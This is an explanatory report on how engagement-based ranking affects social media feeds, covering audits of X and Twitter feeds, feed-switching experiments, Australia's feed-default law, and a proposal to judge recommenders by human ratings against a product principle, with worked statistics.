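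Milli and colleagues tested their formula on data about links shared on Facebook, using the six reactions available in 2017 (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry). They assumed that a "love" reaction meant a reader valued the link, and judged the other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. They calculated weights from each month's data and used them to rank the next month's most viewed links. Their weights produced more value by this measure than Facebook's weights or weights based on faithfulness alone. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality websites, although the formula wasn't designed to improve either.

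The re-ranking used old data, so publishers had no chance to respond to it. People can also solicit "love" reactions with a photo of a puppy or a flattering slogan. Milli and colleagues call their choice illustrative and suggest a platform could use surveys instead.

A signal's faithfulness can also differ from place to place. A Facebook employee noted in 2019 that people in Myanmar saw "haha" reactions to serious posts as insults. A single worldwide weight for "haha" would therefore be wrong somewhere, and nobody could have discovered this by counting the reactions.

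### Posts that get the same reactions

Some ranking mistakes can't be fixed by changing the weights on behavioural signals. For example, one article about a new medicine may be accurate and another wrong in a way that most readers can't detect. If people click on, finish and share the two articles equally often, every formula based on those reactions gives them the same score.

Better behavioural signals help when people's disappointment shows in what they do, such as abandoning an article after three seconds. These signals can remove a lot of crude clickbait with little effort, and they are available for billions of posts. But a company can't learn from behaviour alone which signals to trust. Facebook learned from surveys in 2014 what people disliked about clickbait headlines. In 2018, it learned from surveys that many people thought their feeds had got worse, even though comments and daily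 use suggested that the new ranking was working.

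## How much sensational content does engagement ranking add to real feeds?

Platforms rarely publish their A/B test results, so outside researchers have measured the effects of ranking with audits, most of them on Twitter or X. An audit records the posts a ranked feed shows a person and compares them with a baseline, usually the same person's chronological feed. A browser extension can collect both feeds at about the same time, so differences can't come from the person's age or politics, or from that day's news.

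### How an audit measures amplification

Auditors often state amplification as a percentage:

amplification = (share of the ranked feed ÷ share of the baseline − 1) × 100%

Suppose the accounts a person follows publish 10,000 tweets in two weeks, and 220 of them are toxic, meaning they contain insults, threats or obscenities. If the app displays 1,000 tweets without regard to toxicity, about 22 will be toxic. If 33 are toxic instead, the amplification is +50%, which amounts to only 11 extra toxic tweets in every 1,000 displayed.

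The baseline has its own biases, because a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that the most active tenth of the accounts followed by its French volunteers wrote more than half of the tweets. The ranked feed reduced by 22% the share of tweets from accounts that posted more than ten times a day, and roughly doubled the share from accounts with fewer than 576 followers. Many people would consider both changes improvements, and neither concerns sensationalism.

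An audit that uses a chronological baseline can also underestimate the total effect of ranking, because ranking influences the chronological feed too. People follow accounts they discovered in the ranked feed, and those accounts' posts then appear in the chronological feed. People who post also adapt to the ranking, as an earlier section explained, which changes both feeds.

Ranked feeds also include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which made up about 37% of the feeds in the French audit. Comparing whole feeds therefore doesn't separate the effect of adding these posts from the effect of reordering posts from followed accounts. To separate the two, Bouchaud and colleagues counted only tweets from followed accounts in their amplification figures.

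### Did people want the angrier posts?

If an audit finds more anger in the ranked feed, the recommender may be giving people what they want. For example, someone who follows a political commentator may enjoy the commentator's angriest tweets most. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* tested this possibility by asking people about every tweet.

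Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data service for outside developers to get the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

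The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. On a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 standard deviations moves a score from the middle to above 68% of the others, and a rise of 0.06 moves it to above 52%.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
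| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Tweet authors' sadness and anxiety also rose, but only about half as much as their anger. Readers felt more of all four emotions with the ranked feed, including happiness (+0.12). The researchers had predicted that it would make readers happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings on whether people come back. GPT-4 gave similar answers to the questions about the tweets themselves, so the results don't depend entirely on how partisan readers interpret them.

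Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Yet participants wanted the ranked feed's tweets only slightly more overall, and wanted its political tweets less. This gap between revealed and stated preferences on real feeds is narrower than critics of engagement ranking might expect. The ranked feed's slight overall advantage, despite its political tweets, suggests that it was reasonably good at choosing other posts.

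The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated about twenty tweets one by one, whereas people scrolling through a feed skip most of what they see.

### A simulated feed ranked by what people said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues then used the answers to simulate a different feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want to see them. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty the person had rated.

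This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents. Tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while tweets attacking the other side remained about as common. The feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

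The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, and engagement ranking had already selected about half of them. People might welcome polite tweets from the other side, but few may have been available. Tweets also had only three possible scores, so many tied, and the simulation broke ties at random. Another version broke ties by placing hostile tweets lower, which greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more tweets from their own side.

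Both versions had an advantage over a real recommender because they sorted tweets by answers people had already given. A real recommender would have to predict those answers and would get some wrong.

An earlier study of Facebook found the opposite pattern for race and religion. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preferences did. Milli, Carroll and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be a considered choice as well as a reflex. If so, asking people what they want won't remove this favouritism.

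### Do feeds reflect people's values?

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's feeds with their general values instead of their opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 US users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal achievement. A language model trained on human judgements then identified which values each post in the users' feeds expressed.

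The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the order in which their feed favoured them. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. But when X's ranking selected from those posts, it tended to amplify the values that people ranked lower, with a correlation of −0.150.

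The ranking favoured posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and held back posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature. The boost for each value seems to be an average across all participants' feeds. If so, the negative correlation means that X generally boosted values most people rank low, but it doesn't show that X worked against each person's individual tastes. The study didn't measure anger, so it complements the finding that ranked feeds are angrier but doesn't confirm it.

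The mismatch was larger for Democrats (a correlation of −0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a replication, the correlations were −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The partisan gap therefore looks more reliable than the claim that the feed conflicts with everyone's values. Democrats also thought the feed fitted their values less well than Republicans thought it fitted theirs, but both groups underestimated the mismatch.

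Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. Among Democrats, fit with values had a correlation of 0.254 with likes and 0.408 with reposts, but −0.070 with replies. Among Republicans, the correlation with replies was 0.056, also well below those for likes and reposts. If Democrats often reply to posts they object to, this confrontation effect would lead engagement ranking to show them more such posts.

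There is little direct evidence for this explanation. The analysis had only 961 reactions from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of the recorded reactions, so there were probably about 65 replies. Posts that were popular across the whole platform also fitted Republicans' values better, which could produce a partisan gap even if nobody replied in anger. Epstein and colleagues say that future studies must test whether replies cause the mismatch. A Stanford HAI news article went further and reported that people engage more with content they disagree with, but in the paper this isn't true of likes or reposts.

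### French volunteers and American AI accounts

Bouchaud and colleagues measured toxicity in the Twitter feeds of volunteers who had heard about the project in newspapers, on the radio or through advertisements on Twitter. The volunteers installed an extension that recorded their feeds on desktop computers. Between mid-January and early February 2023, toxic tweets made up about 3.3% of their feeds, compared with about 2.2% of all tweets by the accounts they followed, so the share was 48.7% higher in the feeds. In a smaller sample from the previous month, it was 32% higher. The share of negative tweets in general was only 5.8% higher, and the share of neutral ones was 8.7% lower.

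The likely reason is that toxic tweets got more than twice as many replies and likes per view as other tweets, although they got 10% to 20% fewer retweets and quotes. But the ranked feed showed almost no tweets with more than about one reply per 60 views. Bouchaud and colleagues suggest that the recommender drops very popular tweets in favour of newer ones. Many tweets above that rate may also have had few views, since a tweet with 50 views needs only one reply to exceed it.

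*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) replaced volunteers with 1,120 X accounts run by the language model GPT-4o. Each account had one of 14 invented personalities based on US census data and a survey of political types. The accounts browsed both feeds several times a day from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

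Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the ranked feed, a relative increase of 39.2%. Polarising posts, which set social groups against each other in moral terms, made up 14.0% of the chronological feed and about 18.5% of the ranked feed, a relative increase of 32.3%. The share of political posts was 14.2% higher in the ranked feed.

Within these averages, toxic content rose by 80% for left-leaning accounts but didn't change significantly for right-leaning ones. Epstein and colleagues found a similar partisan gap, but the accounts' own angry replies can't explain this one, because the AI accounts never replied to anything. They could open the replies under a post, which X may have counted as interest. X's models had also learned from real people's replies.

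With AI accounts, researchers can run many copies of the same personality, but the accounts may not behave like people. The researchers told the model to react to at least one post in five, far more often than most people do. All the accounts were new, and each followed users selected from X's suggestions, so even the chronological baseline partly reflected X's choices.

### Where the audits agree

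| Audit | Feeds | Main difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and colleagues | French volunteers, early 2023 | Toxic tweets +48.7% |
| Milli, Carroll and colleagues | 806 US users, February 2023 | Anger +0.47 and hostility +0.24 standard deviations |
| Epstein and colleagues | 715 US users, autumn 2024 | Amplified values ran against users' own (−0.150) |
| Morosini and colleagues | 1,120 AI accounts, November 2024 | Toxic posts +39.2%, polarising posts +32.3% |

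Three of these audits found that the ranked feed was angrier or more hostile than the chronological one. They used different people, countries, years and baselines, so the result is unlikely to be due to any one audit's method. The French and AI audits also gave similar estimates for toxic posts, but they used the same software to detect toxicity and so share its mistakes. The ranked feed added one or two toxic posts per hundred and, in the AI audit, four or five polarising ones.

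The audits differ on which political side gains. The AI accounts saw more right-leaning posts in the ranked feed whatever their own politics. Left-leaning French volunteers saw more posts from accounts on their own side, while centre-right volunteers saw fewer from their side and more from accounts further to the right, but only 33 volunteers were centre-right.

All four audits cover a single platform, and their feeds date from before 2026, when X published the code for its current recommender. X has since cut the weight of a reply relative to a like from 27 to 10 and increased its use of penalties. The ranked feed may now add less hostility than it did, but these audits can't show whether it does.

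### Clickbait is a different question

These audits measured anger, hostility, toxicity, political leaning and values, but not clickbait in the narrow sense of posts that don't deliver what their headlines promise. A furious post can accurately describe its content. A headline like "You'll never believe what this doctor found" isn't toxic, partisan or angry, so posts like it could fill half the feed without affecting most of these figures.

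Milli, Carroll and colleagues came closest to measuring clickbait when they asked survey respondents whether they wanted to see similar tweets. People who recognise a tweet as clickbait should say no. But the researchers didn't ask whether a linked article lived up to the tweet, and people can't recognise a misleading headline until they have read the article.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from the first 100 posts in several hundred US users' ranked and chronological feeds, collected in summer 2023. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Entertainment accounts supplied 52% of posts in the ranked feed and 42% in the chronological feed, political activists 27% and 22%, and news outlets 11% and 27%. The ranked feed gave people lighter material and less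 news, but these figures can't show whether it also gave them more clickbait, because much entertainment is what its audience hoped for and some news outlets write clickbait.

Audits of other platforms have also concentrated on politics. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 280,000 recommendations in 323 experiments to compare what TikTok showed to accounts that had started with Republican or Democratic videos. The Czech company Seznam's tests, described in the previous section, did measure clickbait, but they compared new versions of the ranking with an existing one, not with a chronological feed.

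An audit of clickbait could use the same two feeds. Raters would write down what each post led them to expect, then open the link or watch the video and judge whether they got it. This would take much longer than running a toxicity detector, which may be one reason no one has done it. For now, the evidence that engagement ranking promotes clickbait comes mainly from headline experiments, the platforms' own accounts and theory.

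### Does a more hostile feed change people?

People in Milli, Carroll and colleagues' audit felt slightly worse about the other side right after reading tweets from the ranked feed. This reaction might fade within minutes. To detect lasting effects, researchers have to change people's feeds for weeks and then ask about their opinions.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. Guess and colleagues published the results in 2023. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content that people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

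That experiment only tested what happens when people lose a ranked feed they are used to. Gauthier and colleagues also tested what happens when people gain one. Without X's involvement, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of the platform to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the assignment turned ranking on for some people, turned it off for others, and changed nothing for the rest. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

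| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All the effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The switching-off comparison had about three times as many participants, so a smaller sample doesn't explain its lack of significant effects.

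Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts, and people who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. People who switch the ranking off still follow the accounts they found through it, so much of its influence remains. An audit that used these chronological feeds as its baseline would miss that influence.

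The difference may also have arisen because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were unlike everyone else, for example in wanting more control over what they read. The results held after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality. The effects appeared concentrated among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

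Neither switch changed which party people supported, how much more warmly they felt towards their own side than the other, or how satisfied they were with their lives. So X's ranking seems to have changed some opinions without making people measurably more hostile, even though three audits found more hostile posts in the ranked feed.

These findings can all be correct. Seeing 18 or 19 polarising posts in a hundred each day, instead of 14, only slightly changes a person's total exposure to politics, which also includes television, friends and years of earlier posts. Party loyalty is also slow to change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks, while deeper political identities may take much longer. As explained earlier, such experiments also can't detect changes in what people post.

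Larger changes to what people see have produced clearer effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. Unlike people who only switch off the ranking, they no longer saw posts from the accounts they followed. A similar experiment in 2020 found fewer self-reported votes for Trump, but the result didn't meet its researchers' preset threshold for significance.

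### Would chronological feeds help?

Switching to a chronological feed would probably give people fewer angry and toxic posts, and political posts they like slightly better. A chronological feed is also easy to explain and check. But it doesn't reduce clickbait from accounts people already follow, and it gives those accounts a new way to get attention, by posting more often. People would also see less from small accounts and discover less. In Milli, Carroll and colleagues' audit, users wanted the chronological feed's tweets slightly less overall than the engagement-ranked feed's.

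Platforms object that users say they prefer chronological feeds but don't behave as if they do. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, notes that Meta and other companies have repeatedly reported lower engagement with these feeds, but replies that less scrolling may be good for people. Time spent can't show whether it is, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model shorter visits can be better or worse for the user.

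Offering a chronological feed may not change much by itself. X had one in a separate tab in 2023, but 76% of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using the ranked feed, which was the default. Campaigners have therefore focused on defaults.

Australia has adopted a version of this idea. In September 2026, the government announced a plan to make platforms ask new and existing users whether their default feed should include personalised recommendations or show only accounts they follow (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*). Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November. Users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). Companies that break the law can be fined up to 5% of their global revenue, and the opposition has promised to repeal it if it wins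 the 2028 election (ABC News, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*). The law should take effect in late 2027 (Anadolu Ajansı, *Avustralya'da dijital güvenlik tedbirlerini içeren yasa tasarısı parlamentodan onay aldı*).

The plan gives people a choice between defaults, though some coverage, including Hutchinson's, described it as a move to chronological defaults. The Nightly's *Social media laws* reports that safety advocates and the Greens had wanted a feed without recommendations unless the user turned them on, and that the draft fell short of this. The government's announcement also didn't specify that posts from followed accounts must appear newest first, so platforms might still be allowed to rank them by predicted engagement.

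If Gauthier and colleagues are right about why switching the ranking off had so little effect, the choice of whether to use ranking will matter most to people who are just joining a platform. Existing users who turn it off will still see posts from the accounts it led them to follow.

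## What does it mean to rate posts against a product principle?

Edwin Chen proposes that a platform write down its product's purpose as a principle, have people rate posts against it, and judge the recommender by those ratings. Ranking by engagement starts instead from what the platform can count. In *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values*, a blog post from February 2022, Chen recalls working at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and asks why companies that measured active users so carefully had no dashboards for their broader goals. The method appeared on the blog of Chen's company, Surge AI.

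### From a principle to a score

In the Facebook example, the principle is "Helping users feel closer to their friends and family". To score a post against it, the company shows someone the post and asks how much closer it made them feel. They choose from five answers, each with a description. Surge AI numbers the answers from 1 to 5 but scored its own trial from −2 to +2, as in the table.

| Rating | Score | Description |
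|---|---|---|
| Amazing | +2 | The reader wants to phone or meet the person who posted it |
| Pretty good | +1 | Pleasant, like a quick call or lunch, but forgotten a week later |
| Neutral | 0 | The reader would ignore it |
| Pretty bad | −1 | The reader is a little annoyed and might let that person's next call go to voicemail |
| Horrible | −2 | The reader wants to unfriend the person and would turn down a Thanksgiving invitation |

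Most of the descriptions mention something a person might do, such as making a phone call. Without the descriptions, one rater could call a post "pretty good" while another with the same opinion called it "neutral", and the average would partly measure how generous the raters were.

The company then averages the ratings, and a product team can track the average daily on a dashboard. Engineers can compare two versions of the ranking and launch the one with the higher average. They can also train the recommender to rank posts by predicted ratings instead of predicted engagement, as the next section explains. Facebook has goals beyond connecting friends and family, so Chen would add further principles. A homepage might open with one post that connects people to their friends, one that makes them smile, one about a hobby and one that teaches them something.

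Averaging treats one amazing post and one horrible post as equal to two posts that people ignore. A company that thinks a horrible post does more harm than an amazing one does good would have to give horrible posts a larger penalty, or track their share separately. Percentage targets are also misleading on this scale. Surge AI suggests a company could aim to raise its score by 15% in a quarter. From a score of 0.47, that is a rise of 0.07. On the scale from 1 to 5, the same feed scores 3.47, and the same rise is only 2%.

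### Two small trials

In 2022 Surge AI asked 100 of its raters to evaluate their own Facebook feeds. The average rating was 0.47, about halfway between "neutral" and "pretty good".

One rater gave the top rating to a photo of a friend having chemotherapy for breast cancer, because it reminded the rater of the friend's strength. The photo might have scored much lower under a principle about making people smile. Another rater gave the bottom rating to an old friend's anti-vaccine posts, which made the rater angry and less keen to stay friends. If the rater had written an angry reply, a ranking based on engagement would have raised the posts' score. But the trial didn't record engagement, so it can't show whether the bottom-rated posts were in people's feeds because of the reactions they drew.

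*Moving Beyond CTR* describes an earlier trial with books. Chen asked a couple of hundred crowd workers to pick a book they had enjoyed in the past year and find it on Amazon. They rated the first three related books by other authors on a four-point scale, from definitely buying the book to definitely not buying it. For the first suggestion, 47% said they would definitely buy it, 29% might, and 24% disliked it. Over all three suggestions, 68% of ratings were positive for Amazon, compared with 58% for Barnes & Noble. Raters called 51% of the suggestions on Google's Play Store terrible.

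Chen then had workers sort the bad suggestions by what was wrong with them. One rater who had read Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* for its advice on mental tactics was offered a treatise on actual warfare. On the Play Store, 45% of the bad suggestions had nothing to do with the original book and 14% were in another language. In another 32% of cases there was no suggestion at all. This detail is an advantage over clicks, because engineers can see from a low click-through rate that there is a problem, but not what it is.

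Neither trial tested whether people get a better feed when a company chooses its ranking by ratings instead of engagement. The Facebook trial scored one existing feed, with no rival ranking for comparison. The book trial compared three shops, but the missing suggestions show that their catalogues differed as well as their rankings. Chen had no easy way to get ratings for two versions of the same ranking. Nobody trained a model on the ratings in either trial.

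The book raters were also judging books they hadn't read. One marked a suggestion down partly because of its cover. They knew little more than a shopper deciding whether to click, so they wouldn't catch a misleading blurb. To catch clickbait, raters have to open the link before they answer.

Chen has a large financial interest in human ratings. SiliconANGLE (2025), drawing on a Reuters report, put Surge AI's annual revenue at more than $1 billion. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts it at $1.4 billion for 2025 and reports that Chen owns 75% of the company. He already had an interest at the time of the first trial, whose workers came from a crowdsourcing platform he had built. For the second trial, Surge AI recruited the raters, wrote the question and chose which answers to publish. This is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell ratings,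 though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The precedent in web search

Chen takes web search as a model, since search companies use raters as well as clicks. Google has about 16,000 raters, who are employed by outside firms and together speak more than 80 languages, according to its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023). They have to pass a test on the full guidelines, which were 182 pages long in the September 2025 edition.

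Raters give two main scores. "Page Quality" measures how well a page achieves its purpose. A page of jokes can score as highly as an encyclopedia article, but a page designed to deceive people gets the lowest rating. "Needs Met" measures how useful a result is for a particular search. For example, a page about the Turkish city of Batman fails to meet the needs of someone in California who searches for "batman".

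To test a change, Google takes a sample of perhaps a few hundred searches, shows raters the results with and without the change, and asks which they prefer and why. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports 124,942 of these side-by-side experiments in 2023, along with 719,326 search quality tests with raters, 16,871 live experiments and 4,781 launched changes. The live experiments measured behaviour, such as what people clicked on and how often they abandoned a search. So even Google, with thousands of raters, uses ratings alongside behavioural data.

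Google says that ratings "don't directly impact" where a page appears, and people could never rate every page on the web. Ratings affect the order of results indirectly, by helping Google decide which changes to launch and by giving its systems examples of helpful and unhelpful results.

Google uses raters' scores to build its search ranking, according to documents from the US government's antitrust case against the company. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that two of Google's ranking models, RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT, rely mainly on search logs and raters' scores. Notes used as a trial exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), say that engineers fit most of the ranking signals to data such as page content, clicks and raters' labels. In May 2026, John Mueller of Google repeated that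 its guidelines for raters are not a guide to search ranking, though Search Engine Roundtable, in *Google* (2026), added that they are still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank.

Search is an easier case than a social media feed because a query reveals much of what the person wants, and a good answer for one person is usually good for another. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) can therefore instruct raters to set aside their own opinions and preferences and represent the people in their area. Surge AI's raters instead reported their own feelings about their own friends.

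### A launch decision

Surge AI imagines Facebook showing 1,000 raters the top five posts under each of two rankings and launching the ranking with the higher average score. But a higher average can be due to chance, so Facebook needs to know how much the averages would vary if it recruited different raters.

Suppose 1,000 raters score five posts each from the current ranking, and another 1,000 do the same for a new one. The new ranking scores 0.52 and the current one 0.47, a difference of 0.05. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1. (All these numbers are invented, apart from the 0.47.) If the 5,000 ratings in each group were independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the groups, would be:

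1.1 × √(2/5,000) = 0.022

A difference is conventionally considered statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. This difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so the company would launch the new ranking.

However, the ratings are not independent, because each person gave five of them. Someone who is fond of their friends, or who is simply generous, will tend to rate all five posts highly. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3), or 1.48:

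0.022 × 1.48 = 0.033

The difference is now only 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good rankings would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight, so the company can't conclude that the new one is better.

Asking each person to rate more posts wouldn't solve the problem, because the two groups would still consist of different people. Even with unlimited posts per rater, the standard error would fall only to 0.027. If each rater scores five posts, the company needs about 3,300 raters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05.

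It is cheaper to have the same people rate both versions, which is also the most natural reading of Surge AI's description. A generous rater then raises both scores equally, and the effect cancels out. With 1,000 people who each score five posts from each version, the standard error is:

1.1 × √(2 × (1 − 0.3)/5,000) = 0.018

A difference of 0.05 is now 2.7 standard errors, with half as many people. This assumes that the correlation comes entirely from some people giving higher ratings in general. If some people consistently prefer one version and others consistently prefer the other, the gain is smaller.

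If the 100 raters in Surge AI's own trial scored five posts each, and their ratings varied as in this example, the same arithmetic gives a margin of error of about ±0.14 on Facebook's 0.47. That is twice the 0.07 rise in the suggested quarterly target.

### Scoring each feed or comparing them

Raters can also compare two feeds directly. *Moving Beyond CTR* calls scores for single items absolute judgements, and recommends side-by-side judgements for choosing between versions. People find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one, and they can prefer one even when they would give both the same score. If 540 of 1,000 raters preferred the new feed, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about one time in 80.

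A side-by-side test can't show whether either feed is good, so a dashboard still needs absolute scores. The wording of the question matters just as much in a side-by-side test. If the company only asks which feed people prefer, it isn't measuring its principle, so Surge AI would ask which version makes them feel closer to their friends and family.

Chen recommends running these tests before a live experiment and then using them alongside its results. Raters can finish in a couple of hours, while a live test may take weeks, so the company can catch a bad change before any user sees it. But people who look at a feed once can't tell whether they would be tired of it in a month, which only a live test can detect.

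### Users or trained raters?

A company could get its ratings by surveying users inside the app, but Chen has often preferred trained raters, a service Surge AI sells. Busy users ignore surveys, and changing a survey's wording can mean waiting for a code review and a new release. A principle may also need detailed definitions, such as whether a pet counts as family. These can fill 50 pages of guidelines, which users won't read.

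Chen also objects that only certain kinds of people answer surveys. Chen recalls working on recommenders that scored higher on satisfaction in user surveys after engineers deliberately made them worse.

Response bias can produce this result. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are content and would score the feed 4 out of 5, while the other 400 are annoyed and would score it 2. If 10% of each group answers the survey, the average is 3.2, which is correct. The company then makes the ranking worse, and everyone's score falls by 0.1. The annoyed users also lose patience with surveys, and only 2% of them answer. The survey average rises to about 3.7, although the true average has fallen to 3.1.

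Chen's recollection includes no figures or product names, and Chen doesn't say by what measure the ranking was worse. If the engineers had made it worse at predicting clicks, people may really have liked it better, as critics of engagement ranking would expect.

Chen compares the choice between surveying users and using trained raters to the trade-off between bias and variance in statistics. In theory, a survey of users is unbiased, but its results vary with who responds. Trained raters may differ systematically from users, but their training makes their ratings more consistent. This comparison understates how biased surveys can be. If annoyed people are always less likely to answer, the average rating will be too high however many users the company contacts.

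A consistent bias among trained raters does less harm when a company is comparing two rankings than when it is measuring one. If raters score every post 0.2 too high, the difference between the rankings is still correct. The comparison goes wrong if raters and users like different things. For example, raters may have more patience with long articles because they are paid to read them. Chen suggests calibrating the raters to match the users. If raters were younger than users on average, the company could give more weight to the older raters' scores. This corrects only for characteristics the company has recorded.

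Whether a stranger can judge someone else's feed depends on the principle. A trained stranger with time to check the facts may be better than the reader at spotting an inaccurate article about a new medicine. But a stranger can't tell how close a post makes someone feel to their family. In Surge AI's example, a user called Angela wants to know that her favourite college roommate has landed her dream job. To a stranger, a post with that news is about someone they have never met. A stranger rating Angela's feed would also have to read posts that her friends meant only for people they know.

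Chen had a milder form of this problem with books. Raters can't easily tell whether somebody who enjoyed *Harry Potter* would want to read *Twilight*, so Chen's raters started from books they had loved themselves. But personal ratings include personal quirks. Someone might reject *Twilight* because its hero reminds her of her boyfriend, which is no reason to stop recommending it to others. People who choose their own starting books also tend to choose popular ones, so the ratings provide less information about the rest of the catalogue.

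Thomas and Craswell (2023) describe a similar difficulty at Microsoft in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*. The person who searched is the best judge of a result, but companies can't easily collect enough of those judgements, so they usually rely on third parties, who may get it wrong. Thomas and Craswell used careful feedback from real searchers as the standard for choosing a language model to rate results. A company could check its human raters against the same kind of feedback.

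Surge AI's 2022 trial avoided much of the conflict by paying people to rate their own feeds. The payment gave them a reason to answer, and they knew the friends in the photos they rated. A platform could invite a random sample of its users to join such a panel, though the results would still leave out people who declined.

Rating enough posts for a single launch decision would cost little. If each rating took 30 seconds and raters were paid $20 an hour (both invented figures), the 10,000 ratings in the earlier example would take 83 hours and cost about $1,700. At the same rate, rating a billion posts once each would cost about $170 million.

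### Who chooses the principle?

Chen leaves the choice of principle to the company, but a principle only constrains a company that measures the principle itself. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" began as a promise about friends and family, but staff turned it into points for comments and reshares, whether or not readers found the posts worth seeing.

A company can also choose the wrong principle and measure it accurately. If people rate posts only on how close the posts make them feel to friends and family, accuracy doesn't count towards the score, and a false rumour from a relative could get +2.

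In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues ask "valuable to whom?" A recommender affects the people who read the feed, the people who post, the company, and people who never use the platform. Their interests can conflict, and society may suffer even if the feed is good for each user. One person's values can also conflict. For example, a platform that infers from someone's behaviour that they may be ill could show them helpful information early, but many people would consider that an invasion of privacy.

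Each user could choose a principle, so one person might ask for jokes and another for local news. A platform with ratings for several principles could let people decide how much each one counts. But most participants in the 2023 experiment on X had been using the default feed, so the company's choice of default would probably still determine what most people see. Letting users choose also doesn't help people outside the platform.

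Another option is to involve the public. Stray and colleagues made a small attempt at this by holding a workshop for about 40 people from organisations in the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. Of the 29 who gave their background in a survey, 14 came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from universities. Almost all the participants lived in the United States, so the researchers also drew on sources such as African philosophical traditions that emphasise bonds between people. Their final list has about 30 values, including privacy, entertainment, awe and duty.

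The list wasn't meant to be universal. It also doesn't settle what to do when two of its values conflict, which Stray and colleagues describe as an open problem. The participants had no mandate from anyone else. An elected legislature would have a mandate, but a government that chose a feed's principle would gain influence over what people read, including criticism of the government.

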